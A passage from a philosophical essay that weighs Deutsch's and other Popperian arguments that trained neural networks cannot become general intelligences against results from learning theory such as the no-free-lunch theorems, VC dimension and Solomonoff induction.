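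*The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* (2019), a blog post, quotes the more general form of the argument from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Science often predicts things unlike anything anyone has experienced. Physicists correctly predicted the conditions for an atomic explosion before anyone had seen one in 1945. They also knew, long before anyone had been in orbit, that an astronaut there might see the sun rise every ninety minutes. Deutsch calls it empty to reply, as an inductivist might, that the future still resembles the past in obeying the same laws, because every proposed law, true or false, implies that past and future are alike in conforming to it.

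The calendar example works well against a learner that sees only the first two digits of the year. Recording those digits every second instead of every day would not help such a learner, but different data would. Between 1900 and 1999, the last digit changes from 9 to 0 nine times, and each time the digit to its left goes up by one. A learner that applies the same rule to the other columns gets 2000 as the year after 1999. Page numbers and house numbers, among other counts, show the same carrying from column to column. A program trained on the books and newspapers of 1995 would also have encountered plenty of references to the year 2000.

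Deutsch could point out that the same hundred years also fit a rule on which 1999 is followed by 1900, as a mileage counter returns to zero after its highest number, and that the data fit both rules equally well. That is correct, and it repeats the similarity argument that a learner must already favour some rules over others, because of its design or earlier learning. But programs can have such preferences too. The calendar example shows that crude extrapolation fails, and leaves open whether a program trained on varied data has to extrapolate crudely.

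### Dark matter and the list of answers

A program that predicts the year 2000 may still be unable to explain why calendars exist. Deutsch addresses explanation directly with an example about dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. Programmers can specify a temperature converter before they write it by stating the right output for each input. If they specified a program for producing a new explanation of dark matter by listing the explanations they would accept, it would create nothing new by printing one, because they would already have thought of it. The program would have to work in the right way, and the programmers do not know how to write one that does.

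However, a specification can be a test for acceptable answers rather than a list of them. Someone can ask for a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and itself without knowing that 83 is one, because they can check any candidate by division. Similarly, a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter, work out their consequences and compare these with astronomical data, even if nobody had written down the acceptable hypotheses in advance. Generating them at random would be hopelessly slow, but that is a problem of efficiency, and Deutsch's argument was supposed to be about what is possible in principle.

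Deutsch's theory of explanation gives him a better answer than the list does. Astronomical data test predictions, but countless bad explanations can make the same predictions, as the stories about Persephone show. To pick out a good explanation, a program would also have to judge how hard each explanation is to vary, and nobody has written a test for that. Deutsch agrees with Popper that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth. The astronomers' data settle only part of the question about dark matter, unlike division, which settles the number puzzle completely.

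Physicists have no written test for good explanations either, yet they recognise some. If Deutsch is right about universality, their brains do this by computation, and some program could do it too. Engineers routinely use examples that people have labelled to train programs to do things nobody can define, such as recognising faces. Deutsch could reply that a program trained on labelled explanations would learn only the labellers' present standards, while a great new theory may change those standards. He does hold that objectives are themselves ideas, which people create and improve as they search. That makes the task harder than recognising faces, but it does not show that training cannot contribute to it.

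### Choosing among guesses and making them

Deutsch's objection to Bayesian updating is narrower, and correct within its scope. He gives an example of imitation among early humans, in which someone watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To learn the technique, the watcher must guess what each action is for.

Suppose the watcher has thought of only two purposes. He gives a probability of 0.7 to the other person making a tool and 0.3 to his decorating the wood. He thinks a toolmaker would put kindling in the groove one time in a hundred, and a decorator two times in a hundred. When he sees the kindling, he applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each probability by the corresponding chance, which gives 0.007 and 0.006, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. He ends up with about 54 per cent for the tool and 46 per cent for the decoration.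 The true purpose, making a fire, gets no probability because it was not among his guesses. He might notice that the kindling was very unlikely on either guess and suspect that he had missed something, but he could not use Bayes' rule to work out what.

But a program can have one part that proposes hypotheses and another that scores them with Bayes' rule. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* sides with Deutsch, yet its account of human guessing is almost specific enough to program. It says that people blindly vary and combine old ideas, then discard the ones that fail under criticism. If that is all there is to conjecture, computers can do it. A program could instead start with every computable hypothesis, as in the mathematical ideal called Solomonoff induction, though no real computer can carry this out in full.

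Neither suggestion produces good guesses in a reasonable time. Deutsch accepts that seeking understanding is, in the broadest sense, a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. Calling creativity "just search", as some of his critics do, does not explain how to search well. Deutsch has identified something Bayesian updating leaves out, and it remains open whether training can supply it.

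### Chess and the freedom to stop playing

Any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, but the tree is far too big for a computer to examine completely. According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from narrowing the search to branches likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. This claim is a little too strong even for chess, since faster machines also helped by letting programs examine more positions.

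He contrasts such a program with an AGI that has learned chess. The AGI might abandon a winning line in the middle of a game because another looks more interesting, or borrow an idea from a quite different interest. A chess program cannot consider such things because its designers have excluded them, which is how it manages to play well. In the talk summary, Deutsch and Siskin conclude more generally that AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI.

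This is a fair description of programs whose only outputs are chess moves, since no chess move would count as declining a game. A program that produces text can discuss the rules, suggest new ones or write that it would rather not play. According to The Decoder, Deutsch said in his reply to Altman that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, so he would want to know whether the program had *chosen* to do this. That is a sensible question, but the chess argument does not answer it, because it relies on what chess programs cannot output.

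### An ability that nobody can specify

Deutsch's most general argument applies to programs of every kind. His 2012 essay, *Creative blocks*, says that what distinguishes human brains from all other physical systems cannot be specified in the way that all other attributes of computer programs can. The 2019 essay turns this into an argument against training:

1. To train a program, engineers need a fixed, testable criterion for what counts as a successful output.
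2. No such criterion exists for an AGI. Its successes include ideas nobody has had yet, and also refusals to do what its makers ask.
3. Engineers who want an AGI must therefore give up training programs to meet testable objectives.

Deutsch illustrates the second step by imagining disobedience as a compulsory school subject, with daily lessons and an end-of-term exam. Pupils who attended would be obeying, so staying away would presumably be better evidence of disobedience.

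The conclusion does not follow, because a program's aims may differ from the criterion engineers used to build it. Natural selection also applies a fixed criterion, favouring genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who take vows of celibacy or spend their lives studying prime numbers. If natural selection could produce minds that choose their own aims, a fixed training objective does not show that a trained program cannot choose its own.

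Deutsch also warns that a stream of externally imposed rewards and punishments would be poison to an AGI, as it is to creative thought in humans. This may be good advice about treating a program that already thinks, but it does not show that rewards could play no part in producing one.

### Deutsch's answer from human evolution

Deutsch denies that evolution selected people for innovation. If early thinkers had used their ability to innovate, he argues, each innovation would have created opportunities for more, and progress would have been rapid from the start. Instead, almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation nobody benefited from progress, so the ability to innovate can have made little or no difference to who survived. Preserving cultural knowledge, such as how to make clothes and campfires, did make a difference. People preserved it by imitation,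 and imitating complex new behaviour requires guessing explanations of what the other person is trying to do. In Deutsch's account, this need for faithful imitation drove the evolution of the human brain, but early societies trained their children to conform so thoroughly that the same brains produced almost nothing new.

This theory may well be wrong, but if it is right, it helps the case that training could produce AGI. It says that selection for *copying* produced universal explainers as a by-product, and a language model's early training also rewards copying what people wrote. Deutsch can reply that not all copying requires understanding. Apes imitate some actions using what he calls inborn hacks, although he thinks this works only for behaviour of very limited complexity. A network might have found another hack that works for essays and computer programs. But his account of how people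 evolved depends on complex imitation being impossible without understanding.

Deutsch accepts that programmers might be able to repeat what evolution did, but he gives reasons not to try. He asks whether AGIs might evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual environment, and answers that such an experiment, if it succeeded, would be the most immoral in history, since nobody knows how to carry it out without creating vast suffering. He adds that nobody knows how to keep the new minds from settling into a static culture.

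In his 2012 essay, Deutsch makes a technical objection to evolving an AGI by selecting programs for success in the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a program and tries to tell whether it is a person. He argues that the judge must be able to think, so nobody could automate the selection without already having an AGI. Velthoven and Marcus quote another line from the essay, in which Deutsch compares people who hope to build an AGI before they understand how one works to people who think a skyscraper will fly once it is tall enough. Yet natural selection produced thinkers without a thinking judge and without any understanding of how minds work.

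None of this makes it likely that training a network on text will succeed. Evolution took a very long time, and it changed genes, leaving each brain to learn during its owner's life, whereas training directly sets the parameters that a network's answers depend on. The comparison with evolution is closest for a network that can keep learning in some way while it runs.

### The 2024 restatement

Velthoven and Marcus extend the argument from induction to Bayesian methods, which they consider closely related. Their example is a medical program trained on records in which all the patients with a certain disease were scanned at academic hospitals with the most advanced MRI machines. The program may learn to give a higher probability of disease to anyone scanned on such a machine. They claim that people, by contrast, learn what a cat or a dog is through explanations, without extrapolating from thousands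 of pictures.

Faults like the one with the scanners do occur and can do a lot of harm. But a doctor who had seen only those records might make the same mistake, and records from a wider range of hospitals would help both the doctor and the program. It is also doubtful that a two-year-old who points at a dog and says "dog" has an explanation of dogs.

They also compare current AI to physicists who "shut up and calculate", using quantum theory to predict experimental results and refusing to ask what it implies about the world. In their view, AI can supply results but cannot explain why one theory is better than another. They allow that a program might print an explanation, but hold that it becomes explanatory knowledge only after a human user recognises it as an explanation. Under this condition, nothing a program wrote could ever count against their view, because the credit would always go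 to the reader. Nobody applies this condition to people. When an examiner recognises that a student's thesis contains a new explanation, the student is still the one who created it.

### The 2025 restatement

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, gives the argument a more mathematical form. He defines an AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without bound. He grants that trained systems can absorb vast quantities of existing explanatory knowledge, which is more than Velthoven and Marcus allow. But he denies that training enables these systems to create new explanatory knowledge.

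One of his reasons is that training searches a fixed space of hypotheses. When engineers choose a language model's architecture, vocabulary and maximum input length, they define a family of functions, one for each setting of the parameters. Training selects one of these functions and never adds a new one. If none of them can express the right hypothesis, more data will not help. Thomas thinks a general intelligence must be able to enlarge its own hypothesis space by introducing new variables and mechanisms, whereas a language model's space grows only when engineers rebuild the model or add something to it, such as an external memory.

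How much this matters depends on the size of the family. A keyboard and a limit of a million characters also define a fixed set of texts. That set contains every scientific paper of ordinary length that anyone will ever type on the keyboard, but it doesn't follow that scientists create nothing. Deutsch's own case for the possibility of AGI relies on the fact that a computer with a fixed set of operations can run any program. To show that the fixed family is the obstacle, Thomas would have to name an explanation that people can reach but that no setting of a large network's parameters could express. It would be more plausible to argue that the family contains good explanations but training is unlikely to find them, though a theorem about fixed spaces does not establish this.

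His other reason is the difference between seeing and doing. Suppose it rains on half of all days, a barometer reads low on half of all days, and it rains on 80 per cent of the days when the reading is low. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of rain at 80 per cent, but someone who pushes the needle down should still put it at 50 per cent, because moving the needle does not change the weather. In an imaginary world where low needles *caused* rain, the records could look the same, yet pushing the needle down would raise the chance of rain to 80 per cent. Nobody could tell these worlds apart from the records alone, however many there were. Bayes' rule does not help, because every record is equally probable in both worlds.

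This is a standard result, which Thomas takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it applies to people too. A meteorologist with only the records could not tell which world she was in. To find out, she could push the needle and see what happened, read about someone who had done so, or use what she already knew about air pressure. Language models learn from text that includes reports of many experiments, and reinforcement learning lets a program act and observe the consequences. The result seriously limits learners that only watch, but it does not settle what a program can learn from its own experiments or other people's.

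Thomas also argues that language models often seem to create knowledge in conversation because the human user thinks of the questions, criticises the answers and remembers which lines of thought worked, while the model's parameters do not change. People also tend to keep and publish the successful conversations and forget the others. Thomas calls the result "borrowed intelligence". This account is probably true of many conversations, and one can test it by seeing whether new explanations still appear when nobody steers the model or picks out its best answers.

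Thomas proposes replacing training with what he calls teaching, an open-ended process of conjecture and criticism. He also proposes a research programme named Causal Mechanics, in which changing the space of hypotheses is a basic operation. The programme aims to build systems that let one alter a single causal mechanism while leaving the rest intact, and that preserve an analogy's structure when using it to transfer knowledge between subjects. He expects this to help with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which he attributes to the tangled way they store knowledge. These principles deal more with keeping hypotheses in good order than with generating new ones, and Thomas says he is not offering an explanatory theory of AGI.

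### The premise that the argument still needs

*The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* makes the decisive inference more explicitly than Deutsch does. It says that methods like deep learning "will never lead to AGI" because training a neural network resembles an attempt to implement induction rather than conjecture and criticism.

Popper argued that nobody can derive theories from data. The conclusion about AI is that no system trained on data can produce theories. This does not follow from Popper's thesis alone, because people cannot derive theories from the data they take in through their senses, yet they still produce theories. The conclusion also requires the premise that a trained system contains only what its designers put in and what it derived from its data.

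A follower of Popper cannot easily assert that premise. If deriving general knowledge from data is impossible, a trained system cannot have got any of its knowledge that way. If the system turns out to contain general knowledge that neither its designers nor the people who produced its data had, the only other source Popper recognises is guessing and eliminating errors. His followers would then have to say that some form of conjecture and criticism took place, either during training or while the finished program was running.

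They can still deny that any trained system has ever known such a thing. Or they can accept that training involves trial and error, but argue that this kind is too limited to produce explanations, as biological evolution was before there were people. The impossibility of induction supports neither position, because both are claims about what particular programs do.

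## What the mathematics of learning says about generalising from data

Popper and Miller argued that data never settle which generalisation to draw. Computer scientists have proved a similar result about learning programs and worked out conditions under which such programs succeed. The proofs bear on the first two premises of the argument about AI because they distinguish between what a learner can get from data and what it must supply itself.

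### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and others proved the "no-free-lunch" theorems in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and either reeks or does not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose these features fully determine whether a bowl is tasty. A learner (here, any program that turns data into predictions) has tried the six kinds that are not both hot and bright, and none was tasty. Two kinds remain, both hot and bright, one reeking and one odourless. There are four possibilities for this pair:

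| Truth about the unseen pair | Right answers if the learner predicts "neither is tasty" | If it predicts "both are tasty" | If it predicts "only the odourless one is tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the odourless one is tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the reeking one is tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining prediction, "only the reeking one is tasty", also averages one right answer out of two, the same as tossing a coin. This is true however the first six bowls tasted and however cleverly the learner studied them. The result holds for any number of possible inputs, provided that some are unseen and every way of labelling them counts equally.

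Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation: they test them on data held back from training and keep the one that does best. By Wolpert's reasoning, keeping the one that does worst is equally justified. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert imagines two scientists who use the same set of algorithms in different ways, and finds no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

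This agrees with Popper and Miller. Six bad bowls are logically compatible with any verdict on the other two, just as countless curves pass through three points on a line. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999), calls it a fairly strong result that blank slates do not work. A machine, a baby or a scientist needs some hints or some initial restriction on the possible hypotheses.

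But the theorem does not show that learning is impossible, because its average relies on an odd assumption. There are 256 ways to label the eight kinds of bowl, and weighting them equally amounts to assuming that a separate fair coin toss decided the taste of each kind. Six bowls would then carry no information about the seventh, so no learner could beat guessing. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, conclude that the only chance for learning is to exclude such artificial cases.

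Wolpert answered this kind of criticism by saying that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because his conclusion depends on weighting all possible worlds equally. They think he has given no good reason for doing so, or for supposing that possible worlds have objective probabilities at all.

They keep a weaker theorem that needs no averaging. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. For example, an oatmeal learner might consider only rules that depend on at most one feature. The eight such rules are "always tasty", "never tasty", and two for each feature, such as "tasty if and only if hot".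 The six bad bowls rule out all of them except "never tasty". If oatmeal is tasty whenever it is both hot and bright, this learner gets both remaining bowls wrong, while a learner that started out favouring that rule gets both right.

### What a learner can do with a set of hypotheses

The one-feature learner started with eight rules and discarded seven, so it never derived a rule from the bowls. Many standard methods work this way. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that describing them as working from data alone is misleading, because the user also supplies a set of hypotheses. The simplest of these methods picks the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the examples.

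Suppose the set contains N hypotheses, and the n examples are independent draws from one fixed source. Then the chosen hypothesis's expected error rate on new draws exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the set by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

With a million hypotheses and ten thousand examples, this comes to about 0.026. If the best of the million is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chosen one will on average be wrong less than 8 per cent of the time. The result holds whatever the source is. A learner that picks the hypothesis with the *most* errors is likewise guaranteed to end up close to the worst in the set. So once the set is fixed, the two methods are not equivalent.

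The guarantee does not ensure that the set contains a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that justifying the choice of set raises Hume's problem again, so none of this refutes Popper's logical thesis. But the program, like Popper's induction machine, can find something its designers did not know, which counts against the second half of premise 2, that training only rearranges what people have supplied.

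A program can also test its starting assumptions to some extent. Given *n* examples and a list of *m* learning algorithms, each with its own set of hypotheses, it can run every algorithm on half the examples and keep the one whose result makes the fewest errors on the other half. The expected error is at most √(ln *m* / *n*) above that of the best algorithm on the list. Followers of Popper who say that only a mind can criticise its own assumptions would also have to argue that the list is too short, or that a mind can add new algorithms to it.

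### VC dimension and Popper's degrees of falsifiability

The formula above doesn't help when the set of hypotheses is infinite, like the set of all straight lines. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure, now called the VC dimension, that works for many infinite sets. A set of hypotheses *shatters* some points if, for every way of labelling each point plus or minus, at least one hypothesis gets all the labels right. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection of points that the set shatters.

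A straight line divides a plane into a plus side and a minus side. However the three corners of a triangle are labelled, some line separates the pluses from the minuses. No set of four points can be separated under every labelling. At the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore three.

*Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) describes a guarantee for classifiers found in this way. If future cases come independently from the same distribution as the examples, the classifier will, with a stated probability, reach at least a stated accuracy on them. The guaranteed accuracy depends on the number of training errors, the number of examples and the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no such guarantee.

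If some line will fit three points whatever their labels, then finding one that fits is no achievement, because no labels could have ruled it out. In *Logik der Forschung*, Popper had defined a related quantity, the dimension of a theory, as a number *d* such that no *d* observations can refute the theory but some *d* + 1 can. A straight line passes through any two points, so it takes three to refute the theory that a path is straight. A circle passes through any three points that don't lie in a line, so on his reckoning it takes four to refute the theory that a path is circular. Popper preferred the theory that fewer observations can refute, because it says more about the world and is easier to test.

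Learning theory offers a reason for this preference that Popper refused to give. Salmon objected that Popper's account gives no reason to rely on well-tested theories. Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper might have answered this objection by appealing to a theory's probable *accuracy*, without having to discuss its probable truth. Balduzzi's *Falsification and future performance* (2013) shows that two standard measures related to the VC dimension count how many hypotheses about the data a learner falsifies when it picks its best classifier, and that the learner's performance on unseen data depends partly on this count.

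The two dimensions measure different things, however. The VC dimension is high if *some* arrangement of many points allows every labelling, but a single arrangement of a few points that doesn't is enough to keep Popper's dimension low. No straight line can separate the pluses from the minus when three points in a row are labelled plus, minus, plus, so lines in a plane have a Popper dimension of two, but their VC dimension is three. Popper did not apply his own definition strictly. He gave the dimension of "all planets move in ellipses" as five, although three points exactly in a row would refute it.

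Popper also thought that a family of curves is harder to refute the more adjustable parameters it has. But the VC dimension does not follow the number of parameters. Sine waves whose only adjustable parameter is frequency can oscillate fast enough to match any labelling of any number of suitably placed points. Their VC dimension is therefore infinite, although Popper had called such curves simple.

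Corfield and colleagues' charitable explanation is that Popper was interested in a different activity. Statistical learning is concerned with how well a learner will do on more examples like the ones it receives, while Popper's scientist looks for examples that would refute a claim. Suppose someone claims that a flat surface separates men from women in a graph of weight, height and waist size. The scientist has measured a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. She now searches for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm, who would refute the claim because the man's point would lie on a straight line between the two women's. Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, suggest something similar, and find closer parallels to Popper's idea in the theory of learners that choose which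 cases to ask about.

### Why large networks strain the classical account

Neither measure explains why large neural networks work. A network with ten million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 160 million possible settings. If it learns to classify photographs from a million labelled examples, the formula for finite sets gives a bound of about 7.4, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yet networks of roughly this size classify new photographs well. They can also memorise photographs with randomly assigned labels, so their success cannot be due to an inability to fit wrong labels.

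Part of the explanation must be which of the many well-fitting functions training reaches. The bias would then come from the architecture and the training procedure together, as well as from the set of functions the network could represent. Other bounds take some of this into account, but theorists have not agreed on why training so often favours functions that generalise.

This matters for premise 2, because it is hard to maintain that engineers put the general knowledge into a network when they cannot state the assumptions that let it generalise. Defenders can answer that engineers created the knowledge through the extensive trial and error that led to the present designs. The designs do embody knowledge of how to build a learner. But engineers often use the same kind of network on very different subjects, so the design cannot contain everything the network learns about any one of them.

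### Solomonoff's universal predictor

If every learner needs a bias, one proposal for the least restrictive bias is a preference for the shortest description of the data. Thornton (2011), in *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?*, gives the example of five swans, all white but differing in size and in whether they are flying or swimming. By his measure, the most efficient description is a single pattern that fixes the colour and leaves size and behaviour open. This pattern also covers a medium-sized white swan in flight, which nobody had observed. Thornton presents this approach as a repair of Popper's view that there is "no need even to mention induction", since the method only describes observed data. He grants that its implicit predictions will come true only if the world is uniform.

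Ray Solomonoff developed the most general version of this idea in the 1960s. Consider all programs that a universal computer could run, and give each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that each additional bit halves the weight. After some data have arrived, keep only the programs whose output begins with those data. To predict what comes next, add up the weights of the surviving programs that give each possible continuation, and compare the totals. In symbols, for data *x*,

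M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that symbol *a* comes next is M(xa) / M(x).

For example, suppose the data are 2, 4, 6, 8 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints the even numbers, and the other is 13 bits long and continues with a number other than 10. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor gives a probability of 8/9 that the next number is 10. Infinitely many programs actually fit, but the calculation is the same.

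Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, quote the main theorem. Let a sequence of zeros and ones come from any source whose probabilities some program can compute, and let K be the length of the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for a zero and the true one, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

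½ · ln 2 · K + c

where *c* is a constant. If K is 1,000 bits, the first term is about 347. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so leaving the constant aside, the predictor can expect to make fewer than 35,000 errors of that size, ever.

Solomonoff's theorem is consistent with the no-free-lunch result because it assumes a computable source. If all infinite sequences of zeros and ones were equally likely, the chance of getting one that a program could produce would be zero. Solomonoff's assumption therefore rules out nearly all the cases in Wolpert's average.

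Popper might have agreed with some of this. The predictor starts with every program and uses observations only to eliminate those that fail, so it does not derive any program from the data. He would have objected to the weights, which make the surviving hypotheses more probable as others drop out. But the theorem shows that elimination and a fixed preference for shorter programs are enough, in principle, to learn any computable regularity.

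Nobody can build this predictor, because no program can compute M. A programmer can approximate M ever more closely from below, but can never know how close the approximation is. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, with a simple argument, that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. For any program that predicts the next digit, one can write down a sequence that does the opposite of each prediction. This sequence is computable, since one can run the predictor to produce it. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though another program could predict the whole sequence correctly by following the same recipe.

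The predictions also depend on the programming language, or reference machine. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters with enough data but can determine the predictions when there is little. For example, someone could design a language in which "even numbers up to 8, then 17 forever" takes three bits. According to an essay published by Glass Bead, simplicity is a practical tool that makes sense within a theoretical context, and turning it into a universal formula makes it arbitrary. This seems right at least for short sequences, where the choice of language plays the same role as the inborn point of view in Popper's argument about repetition.

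For Deutsch, the most important limit would be that the predictor forecasts the data without identifying which program explains them. If two programs always print the same output, no data can change their relative weights. If one encoded the tilt of the Earth and the other encoded Persephone's yearly escape, only their lengths would distinguish them, and a short program need not be hard to vary. Astronomers might learn something by printing and studying the shortest program found so far, but the theorem on total error does not require this.

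### Do language models approximate it?

Wan and Mei claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Their argument uses arithmetic coding, which compresses a text using a model's predictions. A token to which the model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. Apart from the unit, this is the same penalty that training reduces, so a better-trained model compresses text into a smaller file. Wan and Mei treat the file, together with a random seed and a count of decoding steps, as a program that reproduces the text and then continues it. A lower penalty means a shorter program, which gets a greater weight. They show that the total weight of these programs never exceeds Solomonoff's total, and infer that it approaches his as training improves.

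But to keep the programs short, they build the model's parameters into the reference machine. The formal theory allows this, since any universal machine will do, but a program for printing *Hamlet* is also short on a machine that already contains *Hamlet*. The calculation no longer counts the billions of parameters, which hold nearly everything the model has learned.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) also point out that a quantity can rise towards a ceiling without getting near it, and that Wan and Mei's proof doesn't show that the programs left out have little weight. They note that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that they do. They add that the training objective only rewards matching the distribution of the data, and has no term that lists programs or weights them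 by length. They acknowledge that a network could still learn to do something like this internally.

They also tested twenty-six language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits from a known collection of programs. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight needs at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, more bits than the code to encode any stream, because it assigns the stream at least a tenth of the probability that the code does. After 24 digits, the best model had needed 4.5 more bits than the code, and the median model 36.5 more, which rules out a mixture with that weight. For the three best models, the gap levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits over 256 digits, as it would for a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight. For others the gap kept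 growing, which is harder to reconcile with any such mixture.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much predictions depend on the starting assumptions. Zenil and colleagues, who promote rival methods of their own, took 48 hidden rules from a collection of 11,250 and revealed the first sixteen binary digits that each produced. A small network trained only on those digits got 54 per cent of the next 64 right and never recovered the rule. An equal mixture of all the rules that fitted the digits got 75 per cent, and weighting them by length, as Solomonoff proposed, got only 65. But the mixtures had the true rule on their list, whereas the network started almost from scratch. The no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect this result, and we can infer little from it about a model already trained on a large part of the internet.

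Their verdict applies to purely statistical language models. They exempt recent systems such as Fable and Astra, which they think also build explicit models, though they still consider these limited.

### New cases and new kinds of case

Most of these guarantees cover new cases only if they come from the same source as the examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that theorists can relax the requirement of independent draws to stationarity, meaning that the source's statistical properties do not change over time, but not much further. Deutsch's favourite predictions are about cases unlike any previously observed. Nobody in 1944 had a sample of atomic explosions, so no bound based on VC dimension would have covered the first one. If explanations matter because they apply to conditions nobody has observed, classical learning theory does not guarantee that a trained program will have any explanations.

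Solomonoff's theorem fills only part of the gap. It allows the source to change character any number of times, provided that some program can compute the changes, but it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. For example, a sequence of a billion zeros followed by endless ones has a very short program, so the total error on it is small. The predictor may still be confidently wrong when the zeros stop, and right ever after. Russell's chicken could therefore have used this predictor and still not expected to be killed.

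So the gap is real, but it does not establish premise 4, because the lack of a guarantee does not prove that machines will fail. The physicists who predicted the explosion had no guarantee either, and on Popper's view no scientist can have one. A critical rationalist therefore cannot reasonably demand one from a machine.

A learned rule can also apply beyond its data. "Print the even numbers" fits 2, 4, 6, 8 and also implies that the thousandth term is 2,000. As Zenil and colleagues observe, a compact law and a flexible curve may fit a set of measurements equally well, but the law gives riskier predictions outside their range, which makes it testable. A network that has learned such a rule gives the same kind of predictions, whether or not a theorem covers them. Experiments are needed to find out how often networks learn such rules.

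The gap also narrows when a learner can ask questions. In a second test by Zenil and colleagues, a program started with eight digits from a hidden rule and received more over fourteen rounds. When it generated the new digits from its own current guess, its accuracy on later digits stayed at 54 per cent. When the true rule supplied digits at random positions, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. When the program chose the positions where its best candidate rules disagreed most, it reached 100 per cent and identified all 48 rules, in about five rounds on average. Its guess fitted all the evidence it had accepted in all three conditions, so the improvement came only from the outside evidence. This is a toy problem, with the right answer among the candidates from the start, but the successful procedure looks much like conjecture and refutation.

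The mathematics would support premise 4 only if it showed that training cannot produce a program that is right about new kinds of phenomena. The no-free-lunch theorem comes closest, but it applies to brains as much as to programs. Wolpert called it a paradox that people infer so well in practice with such limited prior knowledge, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that their own analysis does not fully resolve it. Shalizi suggests that natural selection gave people the right restrictions. If so, a network might learn them from text written by people who have them. Defenders who believe that people have some further ability that no trained program could acquire will not find it in any of these theorems.

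## Whether training a network is already trial and error

Some of Popper's followers describe training as guessing and testing, which would mean that machine learning is not induction and the first half of premise 2 is false. Donald Gillies, once a graduate student in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, instead accepted that learning programs perform induction and concluded that Popper had been wrong to deny that induction exists.

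### The programs that changed Gillies's mind

Gillies recalls in *Popper and computer induction* (2001) that Popper said in a 1967 lecture that people who claim there is induction do not know what they are talking about. Gillies believed this for many years, but by the time he wrote *Artificial intelligence and scientific method* (1996), he thought machine learning counted against it.

One of his examples is Ross Quinlan's program ID3, which turns a set of records into a series of questions. Suppose the records cover eight patients, four of whom have measles. All four have a rash, and none of the others do. Three of the four have a fever, and so does one of the others. Before any question, the diagnosis is as uncertain as a coin toss, or one bit of uncertainty. Asking about the rash removes the whole bit, while asking about fever removes only about 0.19 of it. ID3 therefore selects the rash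 question and produces the rule that patients with a rash have measles, which nobody wrote into the program.

Gillies also discusses GOLEM, which researchers used in 1992 to predict how stretches of a protein fold. According to Imperial College London, they gave it positive and negative examples and background knowledge, such as the size, charge and polarity of each amino acid and which values are smaller than others. GOLEM then produced the rules from these. Gillies thinks such programs carry out the mechanical induction that Francis Bacon advocated in the seventeenth century, and also use some of Popper's method of rejecting failed hypotheses. *Maszyny a metoda naukowa*, a Polish paper on programs that make scientific discoveries, agrees with him.

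Hartmann (2004), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Methodological Implications*, doubts that a successful tool can settle a philosophical dispute. He was answering Gillies on a related question, the use of probability networks in medical diagnosis. He points out that physicists developed quantum mechanics within the Copenhagen interpretation, but the theory's success does not show that this interpretation is right. The analogy helps Popper less on induction, because Popper said that induction does not exist, and a single program that performed it would refute him.

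A defender of Popper might say instead that people had done the important work beforehand. Bloomfield similarly complained that Expert-Ease, another program that produced decision trees, still needed a human expert to judge which attributes were relevant and give reasons, the slow work it was meant to avoid. Ivan Bratko and Donald Michie replied that the available vocabulary limits handwritten rules too. In the measles example, somebody had to think of recording rashes, but the records determined what a rash indicates.

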